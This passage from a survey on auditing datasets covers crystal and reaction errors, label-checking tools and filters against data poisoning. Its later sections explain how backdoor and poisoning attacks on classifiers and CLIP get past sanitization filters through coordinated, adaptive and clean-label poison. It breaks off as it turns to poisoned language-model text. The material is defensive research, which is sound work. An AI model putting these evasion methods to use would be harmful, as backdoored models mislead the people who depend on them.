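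Knowing the type of error would show which repair to try. Gibaldi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable classification of crystal structure error types using graph attention networks*, trained a neural network to recognize three types: missing hydrogen, unbalanced charge, and disorder, where the record mixes several possible positions of the same atoms. They first inspected more than 17,000 structures by hand alongside the original publications. After they removed duplicates, about 11,400 remained, and 56% of these contained at least one error.

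The best version of the network was right about missing hydrogen in 93.8% of structures, about charge in 86.8% and about disorder in 96.1%. It got all three right for 79.7%. About a third of the structures had charge errors, so always answering "no charge error" would score about 67% on that question, much lower than the network's score. The network doesn't repair the errors it finds. It also takes MOSAEC's oxidation states as input, and Chung and Lah warn that it therefore has the same blind spots as that algorithm.

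### Whether clean crystals make better models

The evidence that these errors do harm comes mostly from simulations. Jin and colleagues cite calculations in which carbon dioxide bound to charged frameworks with an energy of more than 100 kJ/mol, compared with less than 60 for the neutral versions. A search for strong binding will tend to pick out such structures because the error inflates their binding energy. Chung and Lah cite a re-examination of the top candidates from eight screening studies, which found 52% of them chemically invalid. That is not far above the error rate of many databases, so most of these errors may have come from the databases without the searches favoring them.

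*LitMOF* (2025) went further in repairing database entries, using language-model agents to compare them with the original papers. In a case study on capturing carbon dioxide from air, structural errors had caused materials to be ranked incorrectly, promoting some bad ones and hiding some good ones.

These results show that cleaning changes the simulated properties a model would learn as labels, but not how much a trained model improves. Jin and colleagues tested how well their tool checks structures, and the neural network's makers tested how well it classifies errors, but neither group trained property-prediction models on both the original and the cleaned data. Faulty structures are still common in training data. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (2025) includes MOFChecker results for its own structures, 16.7% of which had a carbon atom with too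 few bonds.

### Reactions that lose atoms

Chemical reactions conserve atoms, so a balanced record of a reaction has the same atoms on both sides. Few entries in reaction databases meet this requirement. The most widely used public collection, USPTO, contains reactions that software extracted from the text of US patents. *ChemAlgebra* (Valenti, Bacciu and Vergari, 2022) found that fewer than 4.6% of the reactions in a popular version of it were balanced. Text extraction isn't the only cause, since *Completing and Balancing Database Excerpted Chemical Reactions* found that only 7.2% of the reactions in Reaxys, a commercial database, were complete.

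Most of these records are incomplete rather than wrong about the main product. Ethanol and acetic acid react to form ethyl acetate and water, but a patent about ethyl acetate has little reason to mention the water. The record then lacks two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom on the product side, although everything it contains is true. Atom balance would therefore produce far too many false positives as a test for false chemistry.

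Discarding the unbalanced records would also remove whole kinds of chemistry. *CompleteRXN* (Vogel, Noordsij and colleagues, 2026) grouped part of the data by each reaction's structural change. Nearly every reaction was unbalanced in 96.1% of the groups, and nearly every one was balanced in 3.0%. A model trained only on the balanced records would learn almost nothing about the kinds of reaction in that 96.1%.

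Researchers can instead fill in the missing parts of a reaction. Valenti and colleagues added byproducts where the missing atoms left only one reasonable possibility, which brought the usable share to about 44%. Vogel and colleagues trained a neural network to complete reactions and prevented it from finishing an answer until the atoms balanced. On their hardest test, this restriction raised the share of correct completions from 83.3% to 91.7%.

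Enforcing the law made the remaining mistakes harder to spot. The share of answers that were balanced but wrong rose from about 0.7% to 1.8% on the same test, although total mistakes fell by half. The network also assigned high confidence to many of these answers, so confidence scores couldn't reliably separate them from the correct ones.

Agreement with a second method was much better evidence of a correct answer than atom balance. Vogel and colleagues compared the network with SynRBL, a program that completes reactions using chemical rules. On the hardest test, the two gave the same answer for 37.8% of reactions, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. SynRBL produced balanced reactions 78% of the time, but only 35% of its answers matched the reference. Some of the others may have been valid alternatives. On 882,357 uncurated reactions from USPTO, the two methods agreed on about 30%, but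 nobody has a full set of correct answers to check those against.

The effect on trained models is clearest in their predictions of byproducts. Valenti and colleagues tested published models that were trained on the original data and predicted the main product correctly more than 90% of the time. When the answer also had to include the byproducts, the models were right at most 1.4% of the time. They had learned to leave byproducts out, as the patents do. This doesn't show that training on balanced reactions would improve predictions of the main product, and Vogel and colleagues call the effect of balanced data on such models an open question.

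### Measurements of mixtures

In measured data, a law can link quantities that an experimenter determined separately. When two liquids mix, each one's activity coefficient γ describes how far it departs from ideal behavior. At constant temperature and pressure the two coefficients must satisfy the Gibbs–Duhem equation,

x₁ d(ln γ₁) + x₂ d(ln γ₂) = 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the fractions of each liquid in the mixture. If one coefficient rises as the composition changes, the other has to fall by an amount that the equation fixes. A set of measurements that breaks this relation contains an error somewhere.

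Like checks on meters in a plant, the Gibbs-Duhem test needs redundant measurements. An experimenter who records the temperature, the pressure and the composition of both the liquid and the vapor can calculate both activity coefficients and test them against each other. *Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy* (2025) also trained its model on many measurements that lack the vapor composition. The coefficients can't be calculated directly from these, so the model learned to predict the total pressure instead. If someone uses the Gibbs-Duhem equation to calculate the missing composition, no redundant measurement remains to test the result.

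That paper excluded measurements that the Dortmund Data Bank, a large collection of data on mixtures, marks as poor quality. *Learning atomic interactions for the thermodynamics of liquid mixtures* (2026) used the same collection and rejected individual outliers and whole sets of measurements that were internally inconsistent or contradicted other data on the same mixture. Both papers describe these exclusions as data preparation, not as a test of whether they improve the model. The 2025 model also has thermodynamic consistency built in, so its predictions obey the law even where its training measurements were wrong.

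## Audits of labeled data using logical rules and cross-checks

People who audit labels, such as whether a shape in a video is a car or a truck, or which city goes with a zip code, have to write their own rules or compare each label with a second opinion, because no law of nature determines the right answer. Their rules usually have exceptions, so a label that breaks one is weaker evidence of an error than a molecule whose forces don't sum to zero.

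### A car that vanishes for one frame

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduced consistency assertions, which specify which parts of a model's output must agree with each other. Their main purpose is to catch trained models' mistakes, but the same rules also work on human-made labels.

A developer supplies two functions and a time limit, T. The first function gives each output an identifier that shows which outputs concern the same thing. The second lists the attributes that must match across outputs with the same identifier. In television news, for example, the identifier could be the name of the person on screen, and the attributes could be gender and hair color. The time limit rules out flickering by allowing an object to appear or disappear within any T seconds, but not both.

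Traffic video doesn't come with an identifier for each car, so the software assigns one to each new box (the rectangle that marks an object) and keeps it as the box moves from frame to frame. Suppose that a video has ten frames a second and T is one second. A model draws a box around a car in frame 1 with its left edge at pixel 100, no box in frame 2, and a box in frame 3 with its left edge at pixel 120. The software matches the two boxes as the same car. The car has disappeared and reappeared within 0.2 seconds, which violates the rule. A correction function written by the developer averages the neighboring positions and adds a box to frame 2 with its left edge at pixel 110. If the model had labeled the object a truck in one frame and a car in all the others, the software would have changed "truck" to "car", the most common value.

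The correction is a guess, because the violation would look the same if the road were empty and the model had wrongly detected a car in frames 1 and 3.

To measure precision, Kang and colleagues examined 50 random violations of each of six assertions. The model's output was wrong in 88–100% of them, depending on the assertion. The lowest figure was for a rule about objects that appear only briefly, because in six of its violations the software had matched the boxes wrongly and the model's output was correct. The assertions also caught errors that the model had made with high confidence, which a check based on the model's uncertainty would miss.

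Training on the corrections also improved the model. For street video, its detection score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without any new human labels. Most audits based on physical laws have produced less direct evidence of a benefit.

The results were much worse for human labels. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video from Scale AI, a commercial labeling company, and found that 32 of the 469 boxes had the wrong class. A rule that the same object must have the same label in every frame caught only four of these errors. One likely reason is that random frames rarely show the same vehicle twice. Another is that someone who mistakes a van for a truck will probably do so in every frame, so the labels will agree. The rule would also miss deliberate mislabeling if a vehicle had the same wrong label in every frame.

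### Objects that nobody labeled

A rule about matching labels also can't find an object that has no labels. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that looks for such objects in data from self-driving cars. It ranks its flags because expert auditors have time to check only a few.

Fixy starts with the output of a model that detects objects in lidar data, the distance measurements from a laser scanner. It groups overlapping boxes from the model and human labelers, then links them over time into tracks. To find missed objects, it discards every track that contains a human label. Each remaining track is either a real object that the labelers missed or a false detection by the model.

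To tell these apart, Fixy uses features such as an object's volume and speed. Existing labels show how common each value is, so nobody has to write a rule that trucks are about a certain size. The score of a track is the average logarithm of these likelihoods. In an example from the paper, a model detects an unlabeled truck in two consecutive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic meters and a speed of 2 meters a second. If the likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

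(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

The highest-scoring tracks come first, because an object of ordinary size and speed is more likely to be real. However, an oddly shaped vehicle will probably rank low even if the labelers missed it.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on two driving datasets labeled by commercial vendors, the public Lyft Level 5 and a private one. The table compares Fixy with a hand-written consistency assertion, whose flags the researchers ordered either by the model's confidence or at random. It gives the share of each method's top ten flags that were real missed objects.

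| Dataset | Fixy | Hand-written rule, by confidence | Hand-written rule, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft Level 5 | 69% | 39% | 32% |
| Private dataset | 76% | 71% | 49% |

Fixy's advantage was small on the private dataset. The researchers had trained that dataset's detection model on audited labels, so the model's confidence was already a good guide. Precision would probably be lower in routine use, because the Lyft figures cover only scenes in which the researchers had found errors, and the private figures come from a scene that had already failed an audit.

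The Lyft labels had errors in 32 of the 46 scenes. To measure Fixy's detection rate, the researchers searched one 15-second private scene exhaustively and found 24 missed objects. Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten flags for their class. It also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that the organization's auditors had overlooked.

### Which cell in a table is wrong

In a table, a rule can compare one row with another. The rule "one postal code, one city" says that for every pair of rows,

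not (zip₁ = zip₂ and city₁ ≠ city₂)

Suppose a rule requires rows with the same zip code to have the same city. The rows "60608, Chicago" and "60608, Cicago" violate it, but changing either city or either zip code would satisfy it, so the violation gives no reason to suspect one of the four cells more than another.

More rows can break the tie. If three more rows have "60608, Chicago", the misspelled row conflicts with four others, while each of those conflicts only with the misspelled row. The faulty meter in the three-meter example could be identified in the same way, because it was the only meter in both failed balances.

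HoloClean, the repair system that Rekatsinas and colleagues tested on Chicago's food inspections, combines this kind of evidence statistically. It marks cells involved in violations as suspect and treats the rest as clean. For each suspect cell, it then lists the values that often occur with the other values in the row. For example, of the five rows with zip code 60608, 80% have "Chicago" and 20% have "Cicago", so with a 50% cutoff the zip code yields only "Chicago" as a candidate.

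Finally, HoloClean estimates the probability of each candidate. The estimate depends on how often the candidate occurs with the row's other values, whether it would break a rule, whether an outside list supports it and which source supplied the row. HoloClean learns how much weight to give each kind of evidence from the clean cells. It also somewhat favors the value already in the cell, much as data reconciliation changes the readings as little as possible. Because rules count only as evidence, the system can leave a violation in place, which is useful because some zip codes cover more than one town.

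Meter errors have a size, so an engineer looking for a bad meter can compare the correction each reading would need with that meter's usual noise. An error in a table, such as a wrong zip code, may have no meaningful size, but the reliability of the data's source can partly replace a meter's known precision. In a dataset of flight times from many websites, where most cells were suspect, HoloClean used the source of each row as evidence. It fixed 67% of the errors, and 89% of its repairs were correct. A system that used only rules and changed as few cells as possible made no correct repairs. On the Chicago inspections, 77% of HoloClean's repairs were correct, compared with 14% for the rules-only system.

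HoloClean repaired 77% of the errors in the Chicago data when the cutoff for candidate values was 0.5, but only 36% when it was 0.7, because a stricter cutoff can exclude the correct value.

Repeated mistakes are harder to handle. In Medicare's list of physicians, "Sacramento" appears as "Scaramento" in 321 entries. If every row with a given zip code has the same misspelling, the rows don't violate the rule. If most of them do, a majority vote favors the misspelling. An outside list of cities could reveal the misspelling, but it can be hard to match to the data. A competing system that relied on an outside list made no repairs to the physician data because the zip codes in the two sources had different formats.

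### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

A single photograph usually has no neighboring frame or matching row against which to check its label. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) instead compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same dataset.

They first divide the dataset into four parts, train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. After four rounds, every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. Next they calculate a threshold for each class j:

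t_j = the average probability of class j over all examples labeled j

An example labeled i counts as a probable j if the model assigns class j a probability of at least the threshold t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, j is the most probable of them. Examples where i and j differ are suspected errors.

If the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", the method flags a picture labeled "fox" as a probable dog when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.85. At 0.7 it would not flag the picture, even though "dog" would still be the most probable label. The model usually gives dogs a higher probability than that, so 0.7 is weak evidence that the picture shows a dog.

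Counting the suspected label errors for each pair of classes also shows which classes are often confused. In ImageNet, an estimated 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used this method to audit ten test sets. The researchers showed each flagged example they checked to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but the share varied widely.

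| Test set | Flags checked | Confirmed by people | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| QuickDraw sketches | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
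| AudioSet sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The error rates are underestimates because they count only errors that the method flagged. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures and found a problem with the label in 41% of the flagged ones and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the method had left 89% of the pictures unflagged, the researchers put the true rate for ImageNet closer to 20%.

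By these figures, confident learning flagged only about a quarter of ImageNet's label problems. More than half of the problems it missed were pictures to which two labels applied, such as a scene with two objects. If we count only the pictures for which the experts preferred the model's label to the original, it flagged about 40%.

### Unusual examples with correct labels

Crowd workers judged about half of the flagged labels to be correct. Some of these labels belonged to unusual images, such as a small part of an antique sewing machine, a runway seen from inside an airplane's cockpit, and a drinking straw used as a pole in a miniature village. Such images are rare in the training data, so the model confidently predicted a different label.

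The counts give rough false-alarm rates. The method flagged about 5% of the ImageNet pictures whose labels the audit did not overturn, 18% of those in CIFAR-100 and less than 1% of those in MNIST. The rate is presumably higher for rare but correctly labeled examples. Deleting every flagged example without review would remove some of the few pictures from which a model could learn what a cockpit view looks like.

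### Errors that the labels and the model share

Confident learning works when wrong labels are scattered among many correct ones. If annotators label every coyote "dog", the model learns to classify coyotes as dogs, and its predictions agree with the wrong labels. Holding examples out of training doesn't help, because the examples used for training contain the same mistake.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method finds every label error under certain conditions. Examples of a class must be more likely to receive that class's label than examples of any other class are, and the chance of an error must depend only on the true class. An annotator who confuses coyotes with dogs only in snowy pictures breaks the second condition, so the proof doesn't cover those errors, and a model could learn the same pattern.

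More capable models can be more likely to repeat the annotators' mistakes. The test-set audit ran 34 ImageNet models on 1,428 pictures whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet-large gave the original wrong label for 19.6% of them and the corrected label for 66.3%. The figures for the much smaller ResNet-18 were 6.5% and 82.4%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the larger models had picked up the errors from the training labels or from developers tuning them to score well on this test set. The comparison also covers only errors that one model had flagged, so it leaves out any that the model repeated.

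### Language models as checkers

A language model trained on other data is less likely to share a particular dataset's mistakes. *LAMUS* (2026), which presents a collection of US court decisions, used GPT-4 to look for sentences that annotators had put in the wrong category, such as "fact" or "analysis". People then reread each flagged sentence in context before changing its label, since a legal sentence can plausibly belong to more than one category.

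Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, measured how often such flags are right. They studied CT-RATE, a public dataset of chest scans whose labels for 18 abnormalities come from radiologists' written reports. GPT-5.4 read 24,434 reports, and its labels agreed with the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements. In the 97 cases where only one label fitted the report, they supported GPT-5.4 in 72 and the existing label in 25. Accepting all the model's changes in those cases would have introduced about one error for every three it fixed.

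The model did better on enlarged lymph nodes, where the radiologists supported it in 91 of 99 cases. Some of these disagreements were about definitions. For instance, a report might mention a lymph node a few millimeters across without calling it enlarged. On 100 random reports that radiologists labeled, the average F1 score was 93.8% for the existing labels, 95.1% for GPT-5.4, and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. But the models read only the reports, so they could not detect an abnormality that the radiologist had missed on the scan.

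Logic datasets allow a stricter check. Each entry in FOLIO has several statements and a conclusion, in both English and formal logic, and a label that says whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the statements. A solver program can derive the label from the formulas. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) found that the solver's answer differed from the given label 18% of the time. A manual review found that only 8.4% of the labels were wrong, so at least half of the mismatches had another cause, usually a faulty formula. The check can also miss a faulty formula, because the formula may still lead to the right label.

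The manual review found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and in 42 of 100 entries from MALLS, a similar dataset that GPT-4 generated. Correctness was sometimes hard to define because about 18% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries had English sentences with more than one defensible translation into logic.

Brunello and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemma 4, to judge the formulas and suggest replacements. It rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. When people reviewed the entries it flagged as most doubtful, the dataset reached 90% accuracy after they had checked fewer than 20% of the entries, compared with more than 76% for unguided review. The model's replacements must account for part of this reduction, because checking 20% of the entries can fix at most 20% of them, which would leave more than a fifth of the dataset wrong. The system also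 introduced very few errors when the researchers ran it on 213 formulas that instructors had already validated.

A mechanical check can find errors that human reviewers have missed. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests translations of mathematical statements into formal language, partly with a numerical check. In one dataset, this check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and expert review found real defects in all of them. In another, 8 of 12 flags identified real defects. The other four were false alarms caused by mistakes the researchers made in adapting the checker to that project's data structures.

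## Experiments on filters for poisoned classifiers

Researchers who plant poison in a dataset can count how much of it a filter removes and test whether a model trained on the filtered data still misbehaves.

The filters differ in what they treat as inconsistent. Class-center filters flag examples far from the average for their label, and loss filters flag examples that a model fits badly. Some nearest-neighbor filters discard examples that have no close neighbors, while others discard examples whose closest neighbors have a different label.

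Two filters introduced in 2018 use a neural network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. The spectral signatures method looks for an unusual direction in them. For each class, it subtracts the average feature vector R̄ from each example's vector R(x) and finds the direction v along which the class varies most. It then discards the examples with the highest scores

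(v · (R(x) − R̄))²

If a trigger shifts every poisoned image the same way, those images should lie far out along v. Activation clustering instead splits the features of each class into two groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. Among images labeled "cat", for example, the large group might contain cats and the small group might contain dogs with a trigger patch.

### An early success

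Filtering looked promising at first. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier on 800 images of handwritten ones and sevens. Adding 160 poisoned examples designed to cause as many mistakes as possible raised the test error from 3.7% to 39.1%. Their best filter measured the distance from each training image to the nearest of 20 trusted images with the same label. It discarded images whose distance was greater than that of 99% of the trusted images, which reduced the error to 7.0%. On a spam dataset, the same amount of poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter reduced it to 11.6%.

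The filter worked because the attack was not designed to evade it. Poisoned points do more damage to a linear classifier when they are far from the genuine data, so an attack that only maximizes damage produces obvious outliers. Label flipping, which leaves the features unchanged, was harder to filter. Randomly flipping labels raised the error on the spam data to 18.0%, slightly less than the optimized poison did, but filtering reduced it only to 14.9%.

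The experiment also gave the defender 800 trusted images to protect 800 unchecked ones. Training on the trusted images alone should give an error of about 3.7%, lower than the filter achieved. The filter is therefore useful only if it works with a much smaller trusted set. It may well do so, since it compares each image with only 20 trusted ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

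In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters against an attacker who had planned for all of them. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, removing more examples than the attacker had added. Even so, test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews, whichever filter the defender used.

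The nearest-neighbor filter failed because it works only when bad examples are isolated. Poisoned examples that resemble one another are each other's neighbors, so none looks unusual. They can also get past a loss filter, because a model reduces its total loss more by fitting a group than by fitting one stray point. An attacker can coordinate poisoned examples just as they can coordinate false readings from a power grid.

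Class averages are harder to manipulate, and 3% poisoned data barely moved them. But a class-center filter has to accept a wide range of examples to avoid discarding unusual genuine ones, and the attacker found damaging examples within that range.

Some filters still limited the damage. The class-center filter was essential because an attacker could change the model arbitrarily without a limit on how far points could be from the class center. The nearest-neighbor filter contributed almost nothing. The loss filter became much more effective when the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected.

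Weaker attacks had made the filters look more effective than they were. The researchers tested an improved version of Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 attack, which did not account for the loss filter. Against that filter, it raised the error on the Enron data to only 10.0%, while the new attack raised it to 23.7%. A defender who had tested the loss filter only on the older attack would have greatly underestimated the error an attacker could cause.

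These experiments used linear classifiers, and the results varied by dataset. The attack the researchers tried on ones and sevens had little effect, as expected from the certified bounds for that dataset. A person might have spotted the poisoned emails and reviews, because their word counts might not match any readable text, but the researchers were interested in datasets too large for anyone to read.

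### Comparing pictures with their labels

An attacker who relabels a picture creates a conflict between the picture and its label. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Versatile Data Cleanser, a system that looks for this conflict. For each label, a language model writes questions with known answers. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed for flying. A second model, which can process images, answers these questions and some general ones, such as a request to describe the picture. The system discards the picture if fewer than half of the answers fit the label.

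The researchers tested VDC and seven other detectors on six backdoor attacks. In each test, about a tenth of the images had a trigger and a false label. For five of the detectors, the table gives the average share of poisoned images each caught and, in parentheses, the share of clean images each wrongly flagged. ImageNet-100 is a set of 100 classes from ImageNet.

| Detector | What it looks for | Trusted data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
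|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | An unusual direction in the features | 4% | 59.8% (49.0%) | 45.5% (50.5%) |
| SPECTRE | The same, using more robust statistics | None | 77.2% (22.3%) | 45.6% (50.5%) |
| SCAn | Two groups within one class | 4% | 95.5% (2.8%) | 90.0% (1.8%) |
| Confusion training | Patterns a model still learns when other patterns are disrupted | 4% | 97.9% (0.5%) | 80.7% (0.4%) |
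| VDC | A picture that doesn't fit its label | None | 99.9% (2.8%) | 99.9% (1.6%) |

VDC had the same false-alarm rate for all six attacks, because it checks each image separately and doesn't learn from the suspect dataset. An attacker therefore can't change which images VDC accepts as airplanes by adding examples. The other detectors were less consistent. Confusion training, for example, caught 95% of the images poisoned by the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10, but none on ImageNet-100.

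Spectral signatures did worse than chance on ImageNet-100, but the test was especially hard for it. The attacker took 50 images from each of 99 classes and gave them all the label of the remaining class, which had only 500 genuine images. Poison therefore made up 91% of this target class, so the genuine images were the outliers. For four of the six attacks, the results are exactly what one would expect if the filter had discarded half of every class, including all 500 genuine images in the target class. On CIFAR-10, poison made up 47% of the target class, so the poisoned images were hardly outliers there either.

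A high detection rate may not be enough to remove a backdoor. SCAn caught 93.5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned by an attack called Blended but missed about 290. After retraining on the filtered data, the trigger still worked 32% of the time, compared with 1.2% when the filter was VDC, which missed about six of the poisoned images.

False alarms matter more when poison is rare. If an attacker planted only 50 images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, VDC would likely flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 1,370 clean images. A person would have a lot to review, but automatically discarding all the flagged images would remove less than 3% of the data.

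The same check can also find accidental labeling errors. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels randomly changed, VDC found 98.8% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the correct labels. Confident learning, which compares labels with a model's predictions, found 85.1% and wrongly flagged 8.8%. On a dataset containing both poison and accidental errors, SCAn's overall detection rate fell to 46%. Poison made up about 47% of the bad examples, so SCAn was probably still finding most of the poison but few of the accidental errors.

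### Comparing pictures with their captions

Many image models learn from captions instead of labels. CLIP, a widely used method, trains one network on images and another on text so that a picture and its caption have similar representations. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that a trigger can work after an attacker has poisoned only 0.01% of the pairs, compared with the usual 1–10% for models trained on labels. Captions also don't divide the data into classes, so filters that rely on a class average can't be used.

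The obvious check is to measure the similarity between the image and its caption. But ordinary web captions often describe their pictures badly, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, found that the similarity scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. Their method, CASCADE, first estimates how similar a good caption would be. A captioning network converts the image into a text representation, and the method calculates

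Δ = |similarity of image and generated text − similarity of image and actual caption|

Suppose a picture of a deer has a similarity of 0.30 with the generated text. If its real caption scores 0.28, Δ is 0.02. If an attacker replaces the caption with "an image of a cat" and the similarity falls to 0.15, Δ rises to 0.15. CASCADE accepts clearly consistent pairs and treats those with the largest Δ as probable poison. It then compares the captions of the remaining, doubtful pairs with those of the probable poison, because an attacker who wants to associate a trigger with cats will tend to use many similar captions about cats.

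The researchers tested CASCADE on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. When the threshold was low enough to catch every poisoned pair, the method also flagged an average of 5.79% of clean pairs, so about 92% of the flagged pairs would be clean. Finding that threshold required knowing which pairs were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

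Huang and colleagues looked at how isolated each example is in the representation that CLIP learns. If k-dist(q) is the distance from example q to its k-th nearest neighbor, one of their scores is the average, over those k neighbors o, of

k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

An example scores close to 1 if it is about as far from its k-th nearest neighbor as its neighbors are from theirs, and 3 if it is three times as far. Poisoned examples tended to be in much sparser neighborhoods than clean ones, so general-purpose outlier detectors found them easily, but some detectors built for labeled data failed. Checking CC3M took less than 15 minutes on four high-end GPUs.

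Huang and colleagues ran their detectors on the original CC3M and found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. A popular public model trained on the data had learned it. Such a backdoor is harmful whatever its origin, so a filter that finds it is useful even without an attack.

### Poison with correct labels

Checks on labels and captions work against attacks that give an image a false label or caption. Clean-label poison is correctly labeled, so it passes these checks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system, VDC, is unsuitable for these attacks. One of the six attacks in their comparison, SIG, originally left labels unchanged, but they changed the labels in their version. VDC's 99.8% detection rate on SIG therefore doesn't apply to the original attack.

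The same problem arises with captions. An attacker can add a trigger to pictures whose captions already name the target, so each caption still matches its picture. A check that measures how isolated the examples are doesn't depend on a false caption, so it could still work in principle.

Yang and colleagues, who found that discarding high-loss images mostly removed clean data, looked for clean-label poison by its effect on training. Each example's gradient determines the direction in which the example changes the model's parameters. The poison they studied is meant to make the model misclassify one particular picture, so its gradient has to resemble the one that picture would produce with a false label. During training, the gradients of the most effective poisoned examples diverge from those of their class. They also differ from one another, because each example started as a different image.

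The filter repeatedly selects representative examples from each class and assigns the others to the representative with the most similar gradient. It drops any representative with no other examples assigned to it. The filter needs no trusted data, and it greatly reduced the success of existing attacks with only a slight loss of accuracy, but it has to run during training because the gradients depend on the model.

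Other detectors have done badly on newer clean-label attacks. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested existing defenses against a new backdoor on CIFAR-10. PoisonSpot, which had trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, caught 5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.8% of the clean ones, which is far worse than flagging images at random. FREAK, which checks inputs to the finished model for triggers, used only 160 trusted images. It caught 49.1% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 13.9% of the others.

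### Results on other datasets

Detectors that work on one dataset often fail on another. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that more than 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet. It then tested 15 defenses in more than 3,000 experiments, using five attacks, three datasets and four network designs.

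Spectral signatures often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, triggers worked an average of 41.4% of the time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95.3% of the time when 20% was. Another filter, incompatibility clustering, groups training examples by whether learning from one group helps the model with another. It failed against BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, which still succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100.

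Meta-Sift, which tries to select a clean subset of the data, was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet. It reduced the trigger's success rate to 1% or less while the models remained 66–80% accurate. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy was below 13% even without poison, and Meta-Sift stopped Narcissus, a clean-label attack, only by making the model nearly useless. The best compromise was a defense that changes the training process instead of filtering the data. It reduced Narcissus's success rate to about 22%, with an accuracy of about 53%.

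Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, which they say probably understates how well some of them work. A defender would also have trouble tuning a filter without some idea of what the poison looks like. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the trigger's success rate varied widely by chance for more than half of the defenses.

Many defenses also need data that the defender knows is clean. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compared recent methods, including some that repair a model or change its training. The clean data they required ranged from 0.2% of the training set for ASD to 10% for PDB, or from 100 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Collecting 100 trusted images is easy, but 10% of a web dataset of hundreds of millions of images is far too many to check by hand.

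### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The researchers tested VDC and the detectors in its table on fixed attacks from earlier papers, which they didn't redesign to defeat each filter. Abad and colleagues did the same in their experiments. There is much less evidence about attackers who know the defense. In Abad and colleagues' review, researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of the defenses, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

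Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat filters based on a classifier's internal features by using poisoned images whose features resemble those of clean images. The poisoned images don't have to match their false labels, because these filters don't check for a match.

A picture-and-label check is harder to evade in this way. An attacker who keeps the false label must make the picture look like the false class to the model that checks it. The attacker might manage this with changes that a person wouldn't notice, or might switch to clean-label poison, in which the labels match the pictures. VDC's results on fixed attacks don't measure how hard either would be.

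Chen and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on CASCADE and report that it remained effective. A statistical guarantee limits the chance that the method's second stage accepts a poisoned pair. But the guarantee assumes that the poisoned pair and the reference pairs are exchangeable, meaning they behave like random draws from the same source. An attacker who writes varied captions could break that assumption. The reference pairs are also just the ones with the largest Δ, so in a clean dataset they would be ordinary pictures with bad captions, and the method would look for more captions like those.

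## Experiments on checking language-model training text

Most text used to train language models has no separate label that could conflict with it, as the label "cat" conflicts with a picture of a dog. A document's author controls all of its content, but a checker can still compare its statements with an outside source of facts. This may expose poison made up of false statements, but a document can also change a model's behavior without stating anything false.

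### False medical statements

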